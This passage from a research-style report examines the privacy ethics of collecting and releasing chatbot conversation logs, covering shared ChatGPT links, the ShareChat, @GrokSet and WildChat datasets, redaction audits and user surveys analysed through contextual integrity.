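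This is a provider making the public-availability argument, and the first half does count in its favour. But the person who posts a link may have received it from the chat's author. If the sister in the symptoms case pastes the link into a patients' forum to ask for advice, a search engine may find the page even though the author shared it only with her.

### What deletion reaches

A page removed from Google's index can remain available elsewhere on the web. After OpenAI removed nearly 50,000 conversations from the index, Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported 110,000 in the Wayback Machine, the non-profit Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. In one, a person who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company asked how to get the lowest possible price from an indigenous Amazonian community the company intended to displace. In another, someone writing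 in Arabic had ChatGPT compose a story attacking the Egyptian president, and the conversation contained enough context to trace the author. A journalist might justify reading both, but the second could put its author in danger from the government.

Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked for its shared links to be removed and that he would probably honour such a request. The journalist behind Hakan later found, in *Edition 5*, that the ChatGPT conversations no longer seemed accessible on the Wayback Machine. By then other people had made their own copies. The Washington Post's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*, for example, drew on archived links.

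Deleting a shared link stops future access to the page, and deleting the conversation or the whole account also removes the link. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these steps removes a copy that a recipient has saved to their own account. They also don't remove copies in datasets stored on other people's computers.

### ShareGPT and the first open chatbots

Developers were training models on shared conversations before OpenAI introduced its own share links. ShareGPT was a free browser extension that let people share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations" with one click. Visitors to its website could browse examples, save favourites and leave comments. Programs could also read conversations from its database through an API.

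In March 2023, the research group LMSYS used about 70,000 of these conversations to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot. LMSYS started with Meta's LLaMA, which could continue a text but had little training in conversation, and trained it further on the ShareGPT examples. LMSYS's *Vicuna* put the cost of this training at about $300 for the larger of two versions. Volunteers had in effect supplied the most valuable input, thousands of realistic requests paired with good answers.

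The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes about 90,000 conversations scraped before ShareGPT shut down its API. People who want the files must accept conditions and share their contact details. This gives the uploader some control over new downloads, but the users whose conversations were scraped have none.

Collecting these conversations is fairly easy to justify under contextual integrity. Someone who sent a chat to a site where strangers browse and comment was publishing it, so a researcher who reads or analyses it does not seem to breach any norm. Training a competing chatbot on it is less clearly acceptable, because ShareGPT invited people to entertain one another.

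### ShareChat

In December 2025, a team at Indiana University released ShareChat (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the largest research use of shared links described so far in this report. It contains 142,808 conversations from five assistants: 102,740 from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude.

Yan and colleagues found shared links by searching the Wayback Machine for every address that fitted a pattern, such as those beginning "chatgpt.com/share/". People often post these links on X, Reddit and Discord, but monitoring all of those sites would have been laborious. An automated browser then opened the pages, clicked on hidden elements where necessary and saved the text. For Claude, this included the "thinking" that the model produces before its answer, which readers must click to see. The team continues to collect new conversations as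 they appear.

Yan and colleagues defend the collection on the grounds that users created and shared the links voluntarily, that the team bypassed no login and entered no private account, and that an ethics board approved the work. The second point distinguishes ShareChat from the Facebook and OkCupid projects, whose collectors used accounts that let them see more than an outsider could. The ethics approval is a weaker defense, since Harvard's board had also approved the Facebook project.

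Users did create the links "voluntarily", but the word leaves out who they expected would read them. The team selected pages by URL format, which was the same whether or not a user had ticked ChatGPT's box to let search engines find the conversation. The ChatGPT conversations run from May 2023 to August 2025, a span of 28 months, and OpenAI offered the box for only about three of them. A few people may have shared an old conversation during those three months, but most of the earlier conversations probably come from users who had no box to tick and whom OpenAI had told that search engines would not index their links.

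In julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025), a programmer reports that Google had never indexed the links of several providers, yet the Internet Archive held links from Grok, Claude, Mistral, Qwen and Copilot as well as ChatGPT. 404 Media reported the scale in *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't show that its author chose to make it searchable.

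An entry in the archive suggests that the address became visible somewhere. Many users may have posted the address on a public forum, and they have little reason to object if a researcher reads the page. But the entry does not show who posted the address or where. Yan and colleagues searched the archive instead of the forums, which let them work at a larger scale but left them without the best available evidence of whom each user meant to reach.

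A user could have kept a conversation out of ShareChat by deleting its link before the team saved the text. The automated browser appears to have opened the providers' live pages, since it had to click on them, so a deleted page would have yielded nothing. Deleting the link later would not have removed the team's copy.

### The claim that unobserved users behave naturally

Yan and colleagues also present ShareChat's collection method as a scientific advantage. Earlier datasets such as WildChat recorded people who had consented in exchange for free use of a chatbot. People who know that researchers are watching may present themselves in a better light, known as observer bias. Yan and colleagues argue that shared links avoid this bias because users decided to share only after the conversation.

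Yan and colleagues' own figures give this claim little support. An automated moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, against 6.05% in WildChat, which is the opposite of what one would expect if being watched made people behave better. They attribute the difference to self-selection, since people tend to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and they say that neither dataset shows the true pattern of use. This explanation is sensible, but it means that ShareChat replaces the distortion from being watched with one from self-selection. Some pages may not be natural conversations, since Nolan reports that marketers were discussing whether to script Grok chats that mention their products to climb Google's rankings.

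The claim that these chats lack observer bias is also hard to reconcile with the defence that users shared them voluntarily. The two are consistent if a user chats freely and later posts the result on Reddit. But if a user sent the link to one friend, observer bias is absent only because the user had no notice that others would read the chat. The same problem arose with the Discord dataset, whose makers called its messages "semi-private".

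### The privacy audit

Before releasing the text, Yan and colleagues ran it through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds identifiers such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, and replaced each one with a "redacted" mark. They then asked a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to look for anything the tool had missed. The model flagged 63,504 of 1,304,722 messages, or about 4.9%.

To check the model, the team read 50 randomly chosen flagged entries, which contained 228 turns, and found that only 3.7% of the flags were correct. Yan and colleagues conclude that the redaction is highly effective. Applied to all the flagged messages, their rate gives

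63,504 × 0.037 ≈ 2,350

messages with leftover identifiers. The estimate is rough. If the 3.7% refers to turns, it rests on about eight of them, and a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 7% would be compatible with such a sample. That would mean somewhere between 1,100 and 4,400 messages, or an even wider range if leftover identifiers cluster in a few conversations.

The check also covers only messages the model flagged. Nobody reports reading a sample of the other 1,241,218 messages, so the audit doesn't measure how many identifiers both the tool and the model missed. If they missed one identifier in 0.1% of those messages, the total would rise by about 1,240.

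After the audit, the team removed 104,823 messages, about 8%, because of unsupported languages or remaining privacy concerns. The published dataset should therefore contain fewer leftover identifiers than these estimates suggest, but the team does not report how many messages it removed for each reason. It dropped whole conversations if most of their messages were in languages that Presidio handles poorly. This precaution has limited effect because, according to Yan and colleagues, the original addresses of those conversations remain available to future researchers. Anyone who obtains an address can read the unredacted page while it stays online.

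A more basic problem is that the audit looks only for identifiers. A former colleague could still recognise the user who wrote about living unhappily abroad, even if every name were removed. The licence restricts ShareChat to non-commercial research and forbids attempts to identify people. This usefully deters academics who value their reputations, but the dataset is open to everyone, and the licence is unlikely to deter a stalker.

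### @GrokSet

On X, formerly Twitter, people can also talk to Grok publicly by mentioning its account in a post, to which it replies in public. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 such threads from March to early October 2025 in *@GROKSET*, with 1,098,394 posts in all.

People use Grok differently when others can see the conversation. Migliarini and colleagues found that the most common topics were political, including Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. Users often asked Grok to settle arguments, such as which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent. Grok's posts received about 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same thread, so people seem to have treated it more as a reference work than as a fellow participant.

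The team released the posts' ID numbers instead of their text. Researchers use a program to fetch the posts from X by ID, so they can't retrieve any that their authors have since deleted. This protects people who delete their posts far better than ShareChat's saved text does, but a researcher who has already fetched a post may keep it, and the paper reprints some exchanges with the usernames replaced.

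It also reduces anonymity. Migliarini and colleagues replaced usernames with placeholders when they processed the threads, but anyone can use a post number to find the original, and the program retrieves the author's username along with the text. ShareChat hides who wrote a conversation but keeps it even after the writer deletes it. With @GrokSet, people can still remove their posts by deleting them, but until then they can be identified. That is probably the right choice for people who argued in public under their own accounts, but it would be much worse for people who wrote about their mental health.

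@GrokSet includes posts by people who were talking to someone other than Grok, because the team started from Grok's replies and worked up the thread to recover the context. If a woman posts about her child's reaction to a vaccine and a stranger summons Grok in a reply to dispute it, her post can become part of a dataset about AI.

### The two-stage test

The first stage compares the flows. The table describes an @GrokSet user who addressed Grok and a ShareChat user who sent a link privately, because private sharing is the contested case.

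| Parameter | ShareChat | @GrokSet |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The user and anyone the user mentioned, before and after | The people in the thread and anyone they discussed, before and after |
| Sender | The user at first, then the research team | The person posting at first, then the research team and X |
| Recipient | A friend or colleague at first, then anyone who downloads the dataset | Anyone on X at first, then mainly researchers |
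| Information type | One conversation at first, then a redacted record in a large collection | Posts in a public argument at first, then threads labelled by topic |
| Transmission principle | The user's choice, with a warning about forwarding, then copying without notice | Open posting that the author can delete, then copying without notice that mostly respects deletion |

For a ShareChat user who shared a link privately, reuse sharply changes both the recipient and the transmission principle, which makes it a presumptive violation of contextual integrity. The change is about as small as it is for @GrokSet if the user posted the link on a public forum. ShareChat contains both kinds of user in unknown proportions.

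The best case for ShareChat in the second stage is that providers hold nearly all the evidence about how their assistants affect hundreds of millions of users. Outsiders who want to check the companies' claims have few other sources, and ShareChat lets them compare five assistants in actual use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used 44,847 of its conversations, together with WildChat, to study when people question an assistant's answers. They found that 31.9% of the answers they examined appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address that the user could check. This finding is valuable to the public and names no one. Defenders can also argue that a redacted copy adds little risk because the original pages, including names, were already public.

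The last point is weaker than it looks because copies of the dataset outlast the original pages. A collection also makes it easy to search for everyone who mentioned a particular illness or employer, which someone with a single link could not do.

The value of the research is harder to dismiss, and it outweighs the objection for some uses of the data. But it does not justify openly releasing every conversation, because the studies would lose little under stricter conditions. The team could include only links that users had themselves posted on public forums, though this would make the dataset somewhat smaller and take a good deal of work. Or it could keep the present collection, let vetted researchers run their analyses without downloading the text, and allow users to have their conversations removed. Biswas and Lin could still have made their counts under either arrangement.

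Collecting shared links also undermines the purposes of sharing, as in the symptoms case. If people learn that any link may end up in a public dataset, cautious users will either stop asking friends for a second opinion on an answer or go back to sending screenshots.

@GrokSet passes the test more easily. Its strongest defence is that people who call on Grok in a public argument want an audience, and that Grok's answers on elections and vaccines may influence everyone who reads them. Outsiders can hardly examine that influence without the posts that prompted the answers. Most Twitter users in Fiesler and Proferes's survey did not know that researchers study tweets, so the lack of notice still counts against the project. However, studying political debate at this scale is close to what people can expect when they take part in it publicly.

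The defence is weaker for people higher up the thread who never spoke to Grok. They did post publicly, and Grok's replies often make no sense without their posts, so leaving those out altogether would damage the research. Migliarini and colleagues could reduce these people's exposure by including only the post that Grok was asked about, instead of following the thread up through as many as 15 consecutive posts without a Grok reply.

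## What chatbot users say about reuse of their conversations

The dispute over ShareChat was largely about what people intended when they created a link, which ShareChat's makers could only infer from web addresses. Surveys offer more direct evidence of what users consider appropriate. They are also relevant to Prégent's objection that evaluators borrow chatbot norms from whichever older setting suits them, because researchers can ask users which rules they apply to chatbots.

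Tran and colleagues built their survey of 300 American ChatGPT users around contextual integrity, which makes it the most relevant one here.

### How a factorial vignette survey works

In a factorial vignette survey, researchers write a short description of a situation (a vignette) with several blanks, fill each blank at random from a list of options, and ask people to rate the result. They can then compare the average rating of vignettes that name an insurance company as the recipient with the average for those that name a hospital. The other details vary at random and should roughly cancel out, so any clear difference comes from the recipient.

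With vignettes, respondents rate a whole situation and never have to say which detail influenced them. If researchers instead asked people directly whether they care who receives their data, most would probably say yes. A detailed template also reduces the problem Nissenbaum identified, that people fill in missing parameters for themselves.

The template told respondents that their ChatGPT conversations had been shared, and had seven blanks.

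| Blank | Options |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Hospital, big technology company, government agency, insurance company, charitable foundation, university computer scientist, university social scientist |
| Country | United States, European Union, China |
| Purpose | Eight options, including training future AI models, creating a public research dataset, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism |
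| Topic | All conversations, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions |
| Consent or notice | Asked for consent beforehand, informed, not informed |
| Anonymisation | Anonymised or not |
| Identifying details | Removed or not |

These options make 7 × 3 × 8 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 10,080 possible vignettes. Each respondent read 30 of them. For each one, they rated how much they agreed that the use was appropriate and how much they agreed that it would concern them, on scales from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. This produced 9,000 ratings on each scale.

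Tran and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model:

*y*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ*x*ᵢⱼₖ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s rating of vignette *j*, and β₀ is the predicted rating of a baseline vignette. Each *x*ᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the vignette contains option *k* and 0 if it doesn't, so βₖ is the number of points that option adds or subtracts. The term *u*ᵢ allows for people who tend to rate everything high or low, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain. In the baseline vignette, an American hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user has been asked for consent, and the conversations have been anonymised and identifying details removed.

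### Low ratings even with every safeguard

The average appropriateness rating across all vignettes was 37.6, and the average concern rating was 67.3. Only the safeguards had a detectable effect.

| | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with every safeguard | 41.38 | 62.36 |
| User not informed | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
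| Total without safeguards | 33.84 | 68.23 |

Removing every safeguard therefore lowers appropriateness by 7.54 points, about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation of 31.3. In the best case, with the highest estimates for recipient, purpose and topic, predicted appropriateness is 44.54, which is still below neutral. Each of those estimates could be due to chance.

Although the average rating was below 50, the spread was so wide that many individual ratings must have been well above neutral. The differences between ChatGPT users' views on reuse seem far larger than the effect of any safeguard on those views.

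In the study by Tran and colleagues, collecting conversations without telling the user lowered the ratings, much as awareness mattered most in Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton's survey of Facebook users. Tran and colleagues emphasise informed consent, but vignettes in which the user was only informed scored 0.37 points lower than those in which someone asked for consent, a difference well within chance. The vignettes also did not specify whether the user had agreed.

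Recipient, purpose, topic and country made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for replacing a hospital with a big technology company, calculated from the published standard errors, is −0.8 to 3.4 points. Compared with improving the user experience, the interval is −2.7 to 1.9 points for training future AI models and −3.0 to 1.6 points for personalised advertising. The survey therefore practically rules out a large average effect for any of these changes.

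The results table has some apparent misprints, which remain in the published conference version. The appropriateness figures for China and the European Union repeat those for two of the recipients, so they cannot be used to judge whether country affects appropriateness. The concern ratings show no effect of country. The table also gives a p-value below 0.001 for anonymisation, but the t-value of −2.36 implies about 0.02. With more than twenty comparisons, one result of that size could easily arise by chance, and the effect of anonymisation on concern narrowly missed significance. The evidence that anonymisation matters is therefore weaker than the evidence for notice or for removing identifying details.

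The published estimates contradict the description of this survey in *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), which says that appropriateness ratings "vary sharply", especially with recipient and purpose. *PrivacySim* reused the answers of 200 of the original respondents to test whether language models could predict those answers, so it is not a replication.

### Whether recipient and purpose really make no difference

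Taken at face value, these results fit poorly with contextual integrity. The recipient is one of the theory's five parameters, and Nissenbaum has come close to accepting purpose as a sixth. If users don't distinguish between a hospital and an insurer, the theory seems to rely on differences that they don't care about.

However, the model estimated the effect of each option averaged over all the others, whereas an informational norm covers a whole flow. People might approve of a hospital using health conversations to assess mental health and object to an insurer doing the same, yet not prefer hospitals in general across purposes such as advertising and fighting terrorism. The average effect of the recipient could then be close to zero even though the recipient mattered a great deal in particular cases. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate more complex flows without raising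 the risk of false positives.

The template also has weaknesses. It does not specify who shared the conversations, so respondents had to guess whether the sender was ChatGPT's provider, a hacker or someone else. Because the blanks vary independently, about half of the vignettes describe conversations that were anonymised but still contained identifying details, or that were not anonymised but contained none. Respondents may have found these hard to interpret.

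Some participants may not have read the vignettes closely. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues required people to spend at least five seconds on each one. This made the survey noticeably longer and participants liked it less, so the team dropped the rule and later excluded anyone who finished in under nine minutes. The added time suggests that some people had been spending less than five seconds on a description of more than 50 words. Skimming would weaken every effect, but perhaps not equally, since each safeguard had its own sentence while recipient, country and purpose shared the opening one.

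Answers to other questions in the same survey suggest that the use does matter. Respondents were fairly willing, at 62.9 out of 100, to give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personal answers. Their willingness fell to 47.7 for improving search results, 46.9 for product recommendations, 32.6 for moderating their social media feeds and 26.6 for making their posts more popular. They were thus more willing to share their history to improve their conversations with the chatbot than for uses elsewhere. The team added these questions after registering its study plan, so the results are more exploratory than those from the vignettes, but the 36-point range makes it unlikely that users treat all uses alike.

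A survey in the United Kingdom had similar results. For *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked 211 people who used a chatbot at least monthly to rate how concerning ten scenarios were on a five-point scale. The table shows five of the scenarios and omits the middle answer.

| Scenario | Not at all or slightly concerned | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
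| The company trains its models on a user's chats | 73.9% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read the chats | 47.8% | 25.2% |
| The authorities use the chats as evidence in a criminal investigation | 54.0% | 29.4% |
| Advertisers buy insights from the chats and target the user with health remedies | 24.2% | 51.7% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions based on the chats, which affect the user's credit score | 19.9% | 59.2% |

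These scenarios can't show which detail caused the concern. The credit scenario changes the recipient, purpose and transmission principle at once, and also mentions a harm. The training scenario mentions no harm and leaves the conversations with the company that already holds them. In the American vignettes, conversations always went to a named recipient, so participants could easily have read "training future AI models" as training by someone else. The two surveys' results may therefore conflict less than they appear to, because British users were relaxed about a provider's own training and American users were uneasy about conversations being passed on.

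A 2024 survey by the American organisation Consumer Reports also found strong resistance to passing data on. According to Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, only 5% of more than 2,000 US adults accepted the sale or sharing of data for purposes that affect the consumer, such as targeted advertising. In the same survey, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

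Flemings and Annavaram also summarise a 2025 survey of 846 adults in China about medical consultations with chatbots. Respondents' willingness to let someone access their information depended strongly on consent and confidentiality, and fell sharply if the recipient would store the information or pass it on. This fits the other results, but Flemings and Annavaram's mistake about the American survey is a reason to treat their summary with some caution.

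### What users know about training

Users' low concern about training means less if they misunderstand what training involves. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Jia and colleagues analysed sensitive disclosures in real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 users. They asked the users to explain how a chatbot produces its answers and what happens to their messages, then discussed storage, training and memorisation with them. Many had mistaken ideas, such as that a chatbot looks up its answers like a search engine. Someone who believes that has no reason to expect a model to memorise a message and repeat it to a stranger.

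Nineteen interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, but larger surveys give some idea. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports the answers of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly, drawn from 3,270 screened in June and July 2024. Of the 906, 53.8% did not know companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed companies did not do so. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, while 76.5% were unsure.

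In the other British survey, a much higher share of respondents, 75.8%, said they had already come across the idea of training on chats. The wording may explain part of the gap, since recognising a described scenario is easier than saying what companies do with one's data. Malki and colleagues suspect many respondents took "training" to mean ordinary product improvement.

Answers to the questions about privacy settings support this suspicion. Respondents saw a mock settings page and were asked what would happen if a user opted out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using the person's data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose those patterns too, and 10% thought the setting would do nothing. About 43% expected that deleting their chat history would remove what the model had learned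 from it within days. Developers have no reliable way to remove what a large model has learned from one person's messages, short of retraining it. Some of the 73.9% who were relaxed about training may therefore have wrongly assumed that it could be reversed.

More recent work suggests that the confusion has lasted. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined how privacy settings affect people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. A training opt-out made people less willing than deletion controls did (odds ratio 0.31, or about a third the odds). Only 14% of those shown the opt-out had used one in earlier emotional conversations. Some participants could not tell whether their messages would train only their own copy of the chatbot or a model everyone uses. One said, "I don't really know enough about how AI models are trained".

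However, knowing about training doesn't always make people oppose it. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of AI companion users, many participants recognised that sharing more could improve the service for themselves and others, but they worried about breaches, long retention and misuse. One was comfortable with companies using information to improve their AI, though still wary because of past security breaches. Asking such people only whether they support training would not reveal their conditions.

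### The gap between concern and behaviour

In the American survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered them more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Yet 47.0% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% had discussed their finances and 26.7% had sought mental health support from it. At least 29% must have both rated such conversations as sensitive and discussed health or wellness in one (82 + 47 − 100 = 29).

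Researchers call this gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their actions the privacy paradox. Sceptics infer that actions show people's real preferences and that their stated concerns can be discounted. On this view, someone who tells a chatbot about their depression can't mind much who else finds out.

Contextual integrity gives a good reason to reject that inference. A person who describes a symptom to a chatbot has accepted one flow of information, from themselves to the assistant, to get help. The vignettes described a different flow, from the assistant's records to someone else, so a person can consistently accept the first and object to the second.

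People also find it hard to get help without disclosing personal details. Some of the British respondents who left such details out found the answers too generic to be useful. Christakis cites a survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers by the consultancy Deloitte, in which 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Respondents named privacy and security as the main condition for trusting it. Others may not notice that they are disclosing anything. In Britain, 36.7% of leisure users told Grosse and Ebert that they entered no sensitive information, but the researchers point out that someone who asks what to do about their depression may not count that as sensitive.

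Not opting out of training would be better evidence of indifference, because it concerns the reuse itself. Only 15 of the 211 respondents (7.1%) in the survey by Malki and colleagues had opted out. But only 61 knew they could, so the other 150 hadn't made a choice. If all 15 were among those who knew, about a quarter of informed users had opted out. These users were probably more interested in privacy than most people, so the figure can't be applied to everyone. The other three-quarters or so knew about the setting but didn't use it. Some presumably didn't mind, as their answers about training would suggest. Others may have given up. One respondent said of consent, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for", and another thought that even people who avoid chatbots end up as data points.

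Flemings and Annavaram see further evidence of the paradox in their experiments with language models. The models often predicted a person's answers less accurately from the person's privacy attitudes than from their experience with AI. But the "behaviour" the models had to predict was answers to other survey questions, including the appropriateness ratings discussed above. Poor predictions may show that general attitudes only roughly indicate what people think about particular cases, but they don't show that people act against what they say.

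### Expecting misuse and accepting it

To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to believe one is owed it. A tenant who has heard what happened to the neighbours may expect the landlord to keep the deposit, and still expect it back in the sense of being entitled to it. The legal phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" can have either meaning.

Asked whether their conversations with chatbots would remain private, the American respondents leaned towards disagreement, with an average answer of 40.0. If such predictions determined what is acceptable, this result would favour reuse, and a provider could gain permission to expose conversations by exposing them often enough. Diamantis fears a similar kind of erosion.

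In an additional analysis of the survey by Tran and colleagues, people who were less confident that chats would remain private tended to rate uses of them as less appropriate. Each one-point drop in confidence went with a rating about 0.15 points lower, so someone less confident by one standard deviation (27.6 points) would rate the same use about 4 points lower. A general distrust of companies might explain both answers, so this doesn't prove that expecting exposure reduces acceptance. But the result doesn't support the idea that people who foresee misuse have agreed to it.

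### What surveys can establish about norms

Asking people whether a use is appropriate comes closer to measuring a norm than asking whether it is likely, but an average rating does not establish a norm. Opinions as divided as these suggest that many uses of chat logs have no settled rule yet, so the evaluator has to go on to the second stage of the test. Two survey findings offer some guidance there, though neither is strong enough to decide a case alone. American respondents objected more when nobody told them about the collection, and British users were far more troubled by the sale of information drawn from their chats than by a company's own training on them.

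The evidence is also narrow. *Beyond PII* (2025) says that research on how people view the privacy of language-model chatbots consists mostly of small interview studies and single-country surveys. The American survey recruited paid participants online. Their average age was 36, and they included too many men, Democrats and graduates to represent the country. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all Americans, let alone all ChatGPT users, who would accept a given use.

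The surveys also have a more basic omission. People tell chatbots about their mothers, former partners and patients, but the surveys asked respondents only about the use of their own conversations, not what those other people would accept. In the symptoms case, the user might agree to contribute her conversation to a dataset, but doing so would also disclose that her mother has multiple sclerosis.

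For now, researchers who want to know what users think still have to ask them, because language models are not accurate enough to fill such gaps by standing in for the missing people. The best model that Flemings and Annavaram tested matched individual answers only 40.4% of the time across five surveys. Predicting the most common answer to each question did better, at 48.8%, although that method had the advantage of using the respondents' actual answers.

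None of the vignettes described a conversation that was already public, so the ratings aren't direct evidence of how users would judge ShareChat. Another survey could test the public-availability argument by adding a blank to the template for how strangers gained access to the conversation. The user might have posted it on a forum, sent a link to one friend, or never shared it. If users care mainly about public availability, they should rate the forum post and the private link similarly when anyone can open both. If they care more about the intended audience, they should rate the private link more like the conversation that was never shared.

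## Logs released with consent, and real conversations used to test models

Unlike ShareChat's makers, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) told users before they started chatting that their conversations might be published. *WILDCHAT* describes how they put two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The researchers covered the cost, and users gave them their conversations in exchange.

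The companies that run assistants hold far more conversations than researchers could collect for public datasets like WildChat, and OpenAI has begun replaying some of them to new models before release. Both kinds of log help developers learn how a model will behave with real people. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published for anyone to read, while ChatGPT's users gave a much vaguer permission for the use of conversations that stay inside the company.

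### How people gave their conversations

Visitors to WildChat didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement that allowed the team to record their conversations and technical details of their devices and connections. The team could use this data for research, service improvement and product development, publish it or pass it to third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. A second window then asked visitors to agree specifically that "my data may be published or shared".

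The first full release contained about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, held between April 2023 and May 2024. The newest version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with traffic from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They started with about 3.2 million WildChat conversations and dropped 677,000 that probably came from shared networks. They found that many of the later entries came from programs that repeatedly sent the same template, for instance to translate texts or pick out names.

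LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as the first WildChat, with a million conversations from roughly 210,000 users. LMSYS, the group that trained Vicuna, let people chat with Vicuna and other models on its website. Its terms of use allowed it to release the conversations, so users agreed to publication when they accepted the terms as a whole.

ShareLM is a browser extension for people who want to donate conversations they have with their usual chatbots. It first stores the conversations on the user's computer, where the user can delete any of them before upload. ShareLM users can decide whether to share a conversation after seeing what it contains, whereas WildChat's users had to decide before it started. The drawback is self-selection, which also affected ShareChat, because people will probably hold back whatever embarrasses them.

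WildChat's offer of free chatbot access in exchange for chat logs was harder for some users to refuse than for others. About 30% of its users' IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, so some of these people may have had few other ways to use GPT-4. They may also have faced greater risks from sharing their chats, because the conversations include political questions, such as whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine. Their consent still counts, because the team asked for it clearly and twice, but these pressures are a reason not to extend it to uses they didn't agree to.

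### What remained after the clean-up

Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in ten languages, using Presidio (which ShareChat's makers also used later), other software and their own rules. They published each user's country and state but replaced the IP address with a hash, a string of characters computed from it.

A hash hides the address, but the same address always produces the same string, so a reader can group one person's conversations together. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, although they write elsewhere that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual. Hashing is also weak protection unless the calculation includes a secret value. The older type of internet address, still in common use, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone who knew the method could hash all of them and look for matches.

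Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, checked what the clean-up had missed. They ran 5,000 English conversations, at most one per hashed address, through a commercial Microsoft service that detects personal identifiers, which flagged at least one in over 70% of the conversations. They also had GPT-4 label the conversations by topic. Almost 15% touched on sensitive matters that identifier detectors aren't built to catch, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

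The 70% figure overstates the danger. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and many of the people may be characters in stories. The detector also sometimes mistook computer code for a web address. But when Mireshghallah and colleagues read the rarer items by hand, such as email and home addresses, they found that almost all had been flagged correctly and many belonged to real people. One conversation contained a genuine passport number. Others contained access tokens, which work like passwords for online services. Such credentials are common in public training data. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that a security company found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

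Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who want a translation often paste in a whole letter or document, presumably without thinking of it as a disclosure.

Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that WildChat may also have attracted people who used it to mask requests for erotica or forbidden content that could have got them banned by OpenAI. These users agreed to have their chats published while relying heavily on anonymity.

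### What the consent covers

The agreement permitted almost everything researchers have since done with the conversations, but some of those uses would still have surprised the users who wrote them. In *AI FICTION IN THE WILD*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations and found that over a third involved fiction. They followed individual users who asked for variations of the same story, sometimes for months, and compared this kind of reading to consuming pornography. They printed one user's successive drafts and released the labelled fiction with a website where the public can browse it.

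Broad consent is still valuable. Researchers can't predict every question they will use a dataset to answer, and people who agree to publication should realise that strangers will read the text for their own reasons. Their consent seems sufficient for what they wrote about themselves in a single conversation.

The agreement is a weaker basis for linking conversations. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include several of WildChat's creators, presents a public search site for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Visitors can filter WildChat by keyword, state or hashed IP address, and clicking an address shows every conversation from it. The first release of WildChat averages about five conversations per address. As in the Discord dataset, details from separate conversations can together identify someone. A user who agreed that the team could record "technical details" is unlikely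 to have guessed that strangers could use those details to bring up all their conversations in the dataset.

The team could have avoided this by giving each conversation a new random number in the public version. Some research needs the links, including Hicke and Tomlinson's study of how individuals' habits change over time, but the team could give a linked version to researchers who apply for it.

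People whom users mention in their conversations never agreed to the release. Deng and colleagues searched for conversations that contained redacted identifiers and the words "Visa Officer". They noticed that several came from one address, read the others from that address, and concluded that the user seemed to work for an immigration firm and had disclosed sensitive information about its clients. The clients had presumably given the firm this information to get a visa. The employee had no authority to publish it, so a clearer consent form for the employee would not have solved the problem. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar case, in which a professor's draft recommendation letter included a student's mark.

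Researchers who quote the conversations can expose people again. Mireshghallah and colleagues changed the names in the examples they printed, but when Deng and colleagues typed a phrase from one example into the search site, the only result was the original conversation.

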